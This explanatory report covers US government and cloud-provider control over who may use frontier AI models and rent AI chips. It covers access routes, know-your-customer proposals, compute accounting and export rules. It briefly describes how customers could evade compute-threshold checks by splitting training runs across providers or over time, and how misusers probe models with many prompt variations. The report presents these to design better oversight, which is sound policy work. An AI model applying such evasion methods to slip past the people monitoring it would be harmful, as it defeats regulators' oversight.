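# Government approval of who may use frontier AI models, and the role of cloud providers in checking users

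## Who stands between a frontier model and its user

An authorisation regime for AI is a set of rules under which a public authority decides, or helps decide, who may use a given AI model and on what conditions. The idea became practical in the United States in 2026, when AI companies judged some of their models too dangerous to offer to everyone and the federal government began to influence who could use them. Many customers never deal with the company that made the model because they reach it through a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure that rents out computing power and often resells access to other companies' models. Cloud platforms already bill these customers and run their log-ins, so they are obvious candidates for checking users. How much they could check depends on the path a request takes from user to model, which varies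 a good deal.

### Models, weights and hosting

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer is the company that trains it and controls its release, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

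Most frontier developers keep the weights on machines that they or a cloud platform control, and let users send in questions over the internet. This is called a hosted model. Users never hold a copy, so whoever runs the machines can cut off their access. Anthropic cut off access to two models worldwide in June 2026, after a US export control order. Amazon later announced that one of them, Claude Fable 5, was available again on its cloud.

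Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can take the file off its website but cannot reach their copies. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, compares this to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and tried for years to keep it inside the country. This failed because researchers had published the methods and competitors could rebuild them. The parallel is loose, since encryption software ran on a home computer and serving a frontier model to many people takes a data centre. But it does show why approving users one at a time only makes sense while the model is available only through a hosted service.

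### Three routes to the same model

The simplest way to use a frontier model is through an account with its developer. The developer handles the log-in, the payment and the prompts (the text a user sends in), and can ask for more information if it has doubts. Anthropic may require a government identity document and a selfie, which the contractor Persona collects and holds.

Other customers go through a cloud platform that resells the model, and how the platform and the developer divide the work depends on the product. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using many developers' models, the developer gives its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. Developers cannot enter those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection*, so they see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. By contrast, Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's platform, whether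 the model is hosted on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. AWS also sells a product similar to Microsoft's, called Claude Platform on AWS.

| Way of reaching Claude | Who runs the model | Who processes prompts and answers | Who runs the log-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
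| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |

Knowing which cloud company bills the customer is therefore not enough to know who can read a prompt. The answer can vary even within one company. Microsoft is the processor of prompts and answers for models that it hosts itself, but not necessarily for others. A law requiring "the cloud provider" to monitor use would apply in some of these cases to a company that holds the content, and in others to one that holds little beyond account and billing records.

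The remaining route is through a product that another customer has built. A law firm might subscribe to a contract-checking tool whose maker buys access to GPT. The firm's lawyers are downstream users, meaning that they reach the model through someone else's account. The developer learns about them only what the tool's maker passes on, which can be very little. OpenAI lets businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* only recommends this and does not require it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to make users register and log in, and adds that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

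Under Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a business can register its end customers, or companies to which it resells Claude, and mark each request with the customer it serves. The business supplies details such as the customer's country and account status, and Anthropic does not verify them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* quotes OpenRouter, a service that relays its users' requests to many developers' models, as a customer. Someone who uses Claude through OpenRouter may therefore have two companies, OpenRouter and AWS, between them and Anthropic, and more if they are using a product built on OpenRouter.

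### Model access and compute access

All three routes give model access, which lets a customer send requests to a finished model and receive its answers without holding a copy. Cloud platforms also sell compute access, which lets a customer rent chips to train or run its own models. The two are easy to confuse because the same companies sell both, sometimes on the same bill.

A cloud platform can observe different things when it rents out chips than when it provides access to a model. For rented chips, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic hardware data probably allow a cloud company to distinguish large-scale training from the ordinary running of a model, and to measure how much computing a customer has used. The company cannot determine finer details, such as what data went into the training, unless it can look at the customer's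 code and data. With model access, the operator does not need to infer anything from hardware data, because every prompt passes through the system it runs.

Heim and colleagues propose four jobs for companies that rent out chips: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules by cutting off those who break them. They place ready-made models outside their scope, but note that the same jobs could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too. Legally, then, a duty to identify people who rent chips does not automatically cover people who send prompts. In practice, a developer that denies someone access to its model does not stop that person from renting chips and running another model whose weights are public.

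### One request, from a hospital to the model and back

Suppose an engineer at a US hospital wants Claude Fable 5.2 to find a fault in the program that schedules operations, and the prompts may contain patient records. The hospital picks Bedrock, partly because of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. AWS lists Bedrock as HIPAA-eligible, but its compliance programmes don't cover Claude Platform on AWS.

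The hospital needs an AWS account and a valid means of payment. AWS has switched on Bedrock's models by default since October 2025 but still has a one-time form for Anthropic's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). On the form, the customer enters its company name, website and industry, describes the intended use, and states whether the users will be inside or outside the organisation. AWS grants access as soon as the form is submitted, according to its *Request access to models*, so nobody can read the hospital's answers first. One of Bedrock's two technical entry points does not require the form.

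Fable 5.2 comes with a stricter condition. Anthropic's *Covered Models* includes it in a public list of Claude models that the company considers a substantial step up in capability and in the risk from misuse. For these models, Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days by default, on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. So the hospital must change a setting to let AWS keep its traffic and have staff review it. Otherwise, AWS blocks the request and returns an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Hospitals with a strict no-retention policy must choose between the policy and the model, although Anthropic has offered some eligible organisations a temporary exemption.

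When the engineer signs in, the hospital knows who they are because it employs them. It can read the prompt if its own software records it, and an administrator can bar one employee or the whole organisation from using a model.

The request then goes to AWS with a credential attached. AWS knows the hospital as a paying account and the engineer only by the label the hospital has set up. AWS recommends a separate user for each member of staff, but ten engineers sharing one key would look like a single caller. AWS rejects the request unless the credential carries permission for this model and the retention setting is high enough.

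Next, the copy of Claude inside AWS's own accounts computes an answer on AWS's machines. Anthropic does not know who the engineer is and cannot see the prompt; Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that its staff have no access to those machines. Anthropic's influence at this point comes from the training and the conditions for AWS that it put in place earlier, and from automated filters that apply to all traffic. Either the training or a filter can produce a refusal.

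The answer goes back to the engineer, and AWS stores the prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Automated systems scan the stored text, and AWS staff may read what those systems flag. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if something looks wrong, AWS may email the account's address to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend access if the customer has broken the terms or does not reply. That email goes to the hospital's contact address, which may not be the engineer's, and only the hospital can reliably connect the prompt to a person. A suspension would apply to the hospital's account.

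These arrangements depend on the companies' terms rather than on technology, so the companies can change who may read a hospital's prompts by changing those terms. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic. Within six months, AWS had replaced that requirement with review by its own staff, and it now shares nothing with developers.

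If the hospital also builds a chatbot for patients on the same account, those patients are downstream users. Their questions look much like the engineer's to AWS unless the hospital passes on some information about them.

### Know-your-customer checks and deemed exports

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, both before and during service. The term comes from banking, where international standards against money laundering require banks to verify identities, keep records and stop illicit payments. Heim and colleagues cite banks as a precedent for cloud companies, along with airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. The Bedrock form, by comparison, is a declaration, and the hospital gets access by describing itself. In a bank-style check, someone would confirm that the hospital exists, find out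 who controls it, and check again if its behaviour changed.

Deemed exports come from a different body of law. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, guidance from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. If a company in Boston shows controlled source code to a German engineer on a temporary visa, it has legally exported the code to Germany. Nothing physical needs to leave the country, as Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* points out. The company needs a licence only if sending the same item to Germany would need one, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. US permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. For a person with two foreign nationalities, the more recent one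 generally counts.

Deemed export rules developed around employment, where an employer can ask to see a passport. A cloud platform can estimate where a request comes from but has no similar way to learn the sender's citizenship, so a restriction by nationality is much harder to apply than one by location. It is also unclear how well the rules fit a hosted model. They cover technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form in which programs run, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. Someone who sends prompts to Claude receives answers, not the weights or source code. To call this a deemed export, a regulator would have to argue that the answers contain controlled technology or that using the model amounts to releasing it.

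### What an authorisation regime has to decide

Any such regime must settle six matters. Companies and the US government have already given partial answers to most of them.

1. Which models. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Anthropic's "Covered Models" are a separate category despite the similar name: the company chooses them itself, publishes the list and considers more than cyber capability.

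2. Which users. An approved-user list can name organisations or individual people. The executive order refers to "trusted partners", organisations that receive a model before the public does, but leaves the term undefined, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* observes. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved partners. If a list names a hospital, someone still has to decide whether its contractors and patients count.

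3. Which uses. The same request for flaws in a program can come from the person repairing it or from a person planning to break in. A regime can approve a user for everything or only for stated purposes, and the narrower approval is worth little unless someone looks at the prompts.

4. Who checks. The developer, the cloud platform, the customer's own administrators and a government agency are all possible. In the hospital's case the best-informed party about identity is the hospital, which also has an interest in keeping its access.

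5. Who can revoke access, and from whom. AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to Bedrock as a whole. OpenAI can block a single safety identifier, or cut off an entire organisation from a model if high-risk requests continue after a warning, usually for seven days. Cutting off an organisation is easier and punishes more people who did nothing.

6. Who hears appeals. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier once it has blocked it. Anthropic can consult the identity records that Persona holds when it reviews an appeal, but there the company is reviewing its own decision.

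## 2021 to 2024: proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the first American plan to make cloud companies check their customers, on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting servers in the United States and had nothing to do with AI. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) linked it to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected a company's software to reach government agencies and other targets.

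Rented servers suit hackers because they are easy to abandon. According to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers used American servers for theft and espionage, then quickly moved to new ones. Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from US companies and sell it on, made the hackers harder to trace. If a reseller keeps no record of a buyer, investigators may never learn the buyer's name. Robert O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

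The order dealt with compute access, which it called "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. It directed the commerce secretary to propose rules that would make US providers verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. The secretary would also gain the power to restrict or ban some foreign accounts. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president wide control over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The act is a poor legal basis for checking Americans, and the rule that eventually followed was also limited to foreigners.

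Cloud companies had no new duties until the department wrote that rule. The department asked for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Commenters said providers collected no standard set of customer details, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. More than two years passed before the department proposed a rule.

### A check for the largest customers

Export controls gave the government another reason to find out who was renting servers. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a KYC check to close this gap and to show the government who was building the most powerful models.

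Egan and Heim preferred to identify customers first and then restrict the dangerous ones, rather than simply ban rentals to Chinese customers. For instance, a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, would need a licence to rent computing above a set amount. A cloud company can enforce such limits because it knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas a chip seller cannot recall a chip or control its use once it has been sold abroad. A ban would also cost American companies business and push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the US government cannot observe.

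The scheme would cover providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Egan and Heim left open whether to include developers that train on their own machines. The scheme would apply only to customers, American or foreign, whose total number of calculations exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into calculations without looking at a customer's code or data.

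The threshold would need regular review. Egan and Heim cited estimates that the computing power used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, training runs would be 8 to 64 times larger after three years, and a fixed threshold would apply to more and more customers. But more efficient algorithms might make smaller runs dangerous.

A customer's total computing use builds up over months, so a provider may not know at the start that the customer will reach the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without having passed the check would lose access. They expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team.

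The check itself resembles the one a company faces when it opens a bank account. The customer would supply:

- its proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number of each key person and beneficial owner (someone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it)
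- a general account of what the computing was for, and details of anyone to whom it was subletting

The provider would compare these details with government registries and watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose. It would keep most of the information to itself and report only customers that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, unclear funding, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and a request for far more computing power than leading models needed.

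Egan and Heim drew on the history of bank regulation to argue for a dedicated unit in the Commerce Department and penalties large enough to deter violations. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to sharp rises in both reports and evasion by customers.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

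President Joe Biden expanded the earlier effort to cover AI with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreigners used US servers to train powerful models, and to extend identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. On 29 January 2024, the department published a single proposal to implement both orders.

Each US provider would have had to run a "customer identification program" that collected at least a customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would collect these details from everyone to determine who was foreign, but would verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They could choose their own methods as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about each customer's true identity. The department decided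 not to require national identity numbers because it considered that too burdensome. Providers would also need a procedure for honest customers who failed the check, and would keep records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

Foreign resellers would also have needed programmes to identify their customers. A US provider with evidence that a reseller had no such programme would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. But the proposed rule did not count US providers' foreign subsidiaries as US providers, so it would not have applied to much American-owned business abroad.

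The duty to report AI training would have been broad, covering any transaction with a foreign person that a provider knew "results or could result in" the training of a large model useful for hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that knowledge included wilful blindness. The provider would have had to report the customer's details and the existence of the training run. The department planned to define the relevant models in later notices. Biden's order had set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

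The proposal would also let the secretary, after an investigation and consultation with other departments, ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person or by people in a foreign jurisdiction that was a major source of abuse. The decision would take effect 30 days after publication. This power was aimed at hacking through rented servers. Heim and colleagues pointed out that it gave the government no explicit way to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

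| | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce Department's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to verify | American and foreign, above a computing threshold | All foreign customers, however small |
| Depth of the check | Similar to a bank's check on a company | Basic details, verified by a method the provider chooses |
| Reports to government | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Large training runs by foreigners |
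| Power to cut off | Customers that break the scheme's rules | Foreign persons or jurisdictions linked to hacking |

The rule appears never to have taken effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a comment deadline of 29 April 2024. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in an archive of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on an unofficial tracking site, still showed no matching final rule, though its records are incomplete. There seems to be no official notice showing whether the department withdrew the proposal or left it pending.

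Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the proposal's training reports, in January 2025. The U.S. *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the Congress that first met that month, still lists the 2021 order behind the identity checks among the measures that shape the national emergency over hacking. The identity checks may therefore still have a legal basis if a government wants to revive them.

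### Four roles for a cloud company

While the proposal was open, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies should do more than identify foreign customers. Governments were starting to require developers to report large training runs and safety tests, but had no independent way to check the reports. Cloud companies, which rent out the chips, could provide one.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, a provider protects weights, training data and algorithms from theft. Providers already do much of this with guards, access controls and isolated networks. Heim and colleagues judge these measures adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes precautions, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

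As a record keeper, the provider stores information about how much computing each customer used. After an accident, investigators could use this information to find out who had built or run the system involved, and governments could track broad trends using anonymous totals.

Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to compare the records with the customer's claims. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models, none of which has to be reported. If all its chips appear to be training one large model, the provider can ask for an explanation, as a bank might about an unusual payment, and can refer the case to a regulator.

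A cloud provider acting as an enforcer denies computing to customers who break the rules. It could also slow or pause a job until a missing approval arrives. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification because the government might order a cut-off based on its own intelligence, or might respond to a provider's finding with a milder measure.

These proposals work best when the cloud provider has no stake in the customer's success. Google trains models in its own data centres, while Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and rules to keep the cloud and AI businesses independent of each other. Without such measures, a provider's report gives little assurance beyond the developer's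 own.

### What the provider can establish

Heim and colleagues think identity verification is feasible if it focuses on the few customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Providers already have customers' names, payment details and IP addresses, but customers can fake many of these. To catch a determined, well-funded impostor, providers might need to investigate customers the way banks investigate risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

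Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. Training a frontier model in 2024 was likely to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with heavy, regular traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. Six cloud companies, interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024, indicated that providers often already collect such data to improve their services.

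Experimental results are encouraging but come from easier conditions than cloud providers would face. Heim and colleagues cite a study that used records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. In most research of this kind, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate could be too high in practice, because a provider that sorted 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, and some of those mistakes could lead it to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

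Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let providers confirm finer details, such as whether a customer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. The technique relies on a protected area of a chip that can certify one fact about a job while hiding everything else. A provider can easily block a customer's whole account, but Heim and colleagues see no current way for it to block a single model on rented machines without inspecting what the customer runs.

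### Counting operations

Compute accounting is an estimate of how many operations a customer has run. The simplest version needs only billing data and an assumption about utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that the customer actually achieves:

operations = number of chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At this rate, the customer would reach 10^26 operations in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. The warnings Egan and Heim propose would come after about 145 and 231 days. With 60,000 chips, the customer would reach 10^26 operations in 48 days.

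The provider knows the number of chips and the hours, but has to estimate the utilisation. At full speed, the 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 116 days, so a provider that assumed full speed would flag the customer after only 40% of that number had been performed. The provider can improve its estimate by measuring activity inside the data centre, using counters built into the chips, memory traffic and power use. But even a perfect count of a customer's operations gives only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a development project may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers experiment along the way.

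A customer can hide a training run by splitting it among providers. Bank customers do something similar, called structuring, when they break a large cash deposit into smaller ones to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. If the cloud customer rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each provider will count only 2.5 × 10^25 operations after 290 days, which is a quarter of the threshold and too little to trigger even the first warning. The arrangement has a technical drawback, because chips that train one model need to exchange data constantly and work best in the same building. Heavy traffic between the four data centres might also reveal the scheme.

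Splitting the run over time is easier. The customer could train with one provider for 97 days, copy the half-finished model to a second, and finish with a third. Each provider would count about a third of the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of computing as well as the total. All three would then see a customer using 10,000 chips at once, which is suspicious in itself, whereas the four providers in the earlier example would each see a customer using far fewer.

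Providers could catch both tricks by sharing information about their customers, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what is allowed and a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Matching names would help only if the customer used the same identity with each provider, so tracking customers across providers depends on good identity checks.

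Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a training run among providers becomes impractical for the models that matter most. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is set just above what existing models used, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this is true of a run of 10^27, but a run only slightly over the threshold could be split between two providers.

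Compute accounting can detect that a customer is running a finished model on a huge scale, but not what anyone is asking it. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. It would take 500 billion such answers to reach 10^26 operations, while someone looking for a way into a hospital's network may need only a few.

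It also applies only to people who rent chips, since someone who uses Claude through Bedrock has no cluster to measure. Under the Commerce Department's definition, infrastructure had to let customers run software that was not "predefined", so a service that only provides answers would probably have fallen outside the 2024 rule. Egan and Heim's scheme also left out the use of finished models.

### Objections and replies

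The month Trump signed the 2021 order, lawyers warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that it could expand the government's ability to monitor and track people who use internet services. Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by saying that their scheme needs only information that providers already have for billing or that customers already give their banks, not access to code or data. Heim and colleagues add that the scheme concerns a small number of large companies, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals.

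This is a fair defence of a narrow scheme, though the home addresses and identity numbers of directors are still personal data. It does not help the 2024 rule, which covered every foreigner who rented a server. Heim and colleagues decline to defend that wider measure, and note that critics had called it ineffective against hackers as well as bad for privacy. (Checks on people who use finished models raise a further problem, since the operator may be able to read their prompts.)

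Such checks can be expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost much less, because it would involve few customers and rich providers.

The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services, so it assumed 25 affected companies for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one. It allowed 20 minutes to check each new account and assumed that each company would check between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year. Even 1,000 seems low for a platform the size of AWS, so the estimate is a weak guide to what the largest providers would have paid.

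Some commenters in 2021 doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers would know how to get round them. By 2024, websites were advertising AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents. Heim and colleagues respond that it is practical for providers to investigate a few very large customers thoroughly. That is persuasive when the customer wants 10,000 chips, but much less so when a hacker wants one cheap server for a week, which was the problem the 2021 order was meant to solve.

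Commenters in 2021 predicted that some foreign customers would leave for providers based outside the United States if the US government could cut off their accounts. Foreign companies might also reasonably worry about what else an American provider would have to disclose. European courts had already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues also mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 40,000 accounts.

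Heim and colleagues take this objection most seriously. They concede that if the United States acts alone, dangerous projects may move to countries with less scrutiny. They suggest that providers report customers from allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would then share some of the information with the US government. They also propose an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering, and raise the possibility of denying advanced chips to countries that refuse to take part. That threat works only while the United States and its partners control the supply of the best chips, and Heim and colleagues warn that carrying it out could hurt the American chip industry.

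## 2025: approved data centres and the unsettled law on remote access

In January 2025, the United States and its partners still controlled the supply of the best AI chips. The Biden administration used that control in its last full week in office to create a system of advance approval for companies that wanted large numbers of chips abroad. Approval applied to the owners of data centres, not to the people who send prompts to a model.

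The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also required one for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Whether a buyer needed a licence, and how easily it could get one, depended mainly on where it was based.

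| Where the buyer is based | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions | No licence, though storage outside these countries must meet security standards |
| Most other countries | Small orders without a licence, larger ones within a national quota | Licence normally refused |
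| China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The bureau measured the quotas in "total processing performance", a score for computing power. Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined score of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. A chip counted as advanced if it scored at least 4,800, so the quota allowed about 165,000 chips with the minimum score, or far fewer of the most powerful ones. The bureau could double a country's quota if its government gave security assurances. The bureau would refuse licences for chips beyond the quota.

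### Validated end users

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user". The government vets such a company once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a licence for each order. The bureau had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into a universal and a national version.

Universal status was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single approval let a company build data centres anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, provided it gave 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. National status was also open to companies from the middle group, but each approval covered only one country. A Brazilian company that wanted data centres in Brazil and Chile would have needed two approvals.

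Each company with national status had its own quota in each country, and this quota rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. The 2027 quota was more than six times the quota shared by all of a country's unapproved buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company's chips did not count against the country's quota. The bureau set the company quotas to keep these data centres about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

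Companies with universal status could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with a million identical chips could put up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be outside the partner countries, with at most 70,000 in a single non-partner country such as India.

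The application had to come from the owner of the chips, and a separate company that operated them needed its own approval. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation, sets out the conditions for approval:

- Each data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard, and get an outside assessor to certify this every year. It could have no windows in the server area, and needed either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
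- The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country.
- It could not depend on advanced chips from suppliers based in embargoed countries.
- It had to account for its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and allow inspections. Companies with national status also had to list their current customers.

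Applicants for national status had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. A company that broke the terms could lose its status and be unable to get more chips. A rejected applicant, however, could still seek ordinary licences.

The customer list is the part of this system closest to a KYC check. It would have shown the government who was renting from a foreign data centre, but not who was using the products those customers built.

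### Controls on weights but not on prompts

The new control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The bureau reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible, because a terrorist group with a copy could use the model indefinitely and more easily remove its developer's safeguards.

The control did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. As published models improved, the control would apply to fewer older closed models.

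A cloud company that helped to train a controlled model for a customer based outside the partner countries was now supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to get one.

The bureau deliberately added no restrictions on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A Brazilian company could keep sending prompts to the most powerful American model even though it could not hold a copy. Validated companies could also rent out chips for running finished models. Under the regulation, this would change only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States.

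This approach makes sense if the main danger is that an adversary gets permanent control of a model or the means to train one. It offers much less protection against a hacker who needs only a few answers from a model.

### Non-enforcement and the Gulf deals

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the Trump administration's reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the bureau's head, told staff not to enforce the rule. The department said it would publish a formal repeal and a replacement rule later.

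In the meantime, the department relied more on older "catch-all" controls, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). These depend on what a supplier knows about how a buyer will use its goods. As a result, companies have more checking to do, but also new opportunities to work with countries that the rule would have limited, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025).

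The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both in the middle group, soon benefited. In late May 2025, they reached deals with the United States that allowed large exports of advanced chips. The deals set strict security and reporting requirements for "a select group of end users", according to a legal advisory on Mondaq (2026), which republishes law firms' articles.

Governments therefore continued to approve particular users, but in a different way. Under the Diffusion Rule, the standards were public and any eligible company could apply. With a negotiated deal, the two governments can choose the buyers and adapt the terms to them, but a rival company will find it harder to learn what it must do to get the same treatment.

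### Selling a chip and renting one out

Many of the conditions on foreign data centres were meant to regain the control a government loses when a chip leaves the country. Renting out the chip instead of exporting it avoids much of this loss. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment submitted to the Commerce Department, compares the two approaches.

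| What a government can control | Chip shipped abroad | Chip rented over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination, but not later resale | Provider can block a country if it checks its customers properly |
| User | Only the first buyer | Provider can check identities repeatedly |
| Use | Nothing after the sale | Provider can measure the amount of computing, a clue to the size of the project |
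| Changes after the start | No means of stopping use | Provider can reduce or cut off access at any time |

Validated status would have made shipped chips easier to track, since inspections and reports can reveal that some are missing. But revoking a company's status stops future deliveries without switching off the chips it already has. A government can also punish violations. According to the advisory on Mondaq, the maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater.

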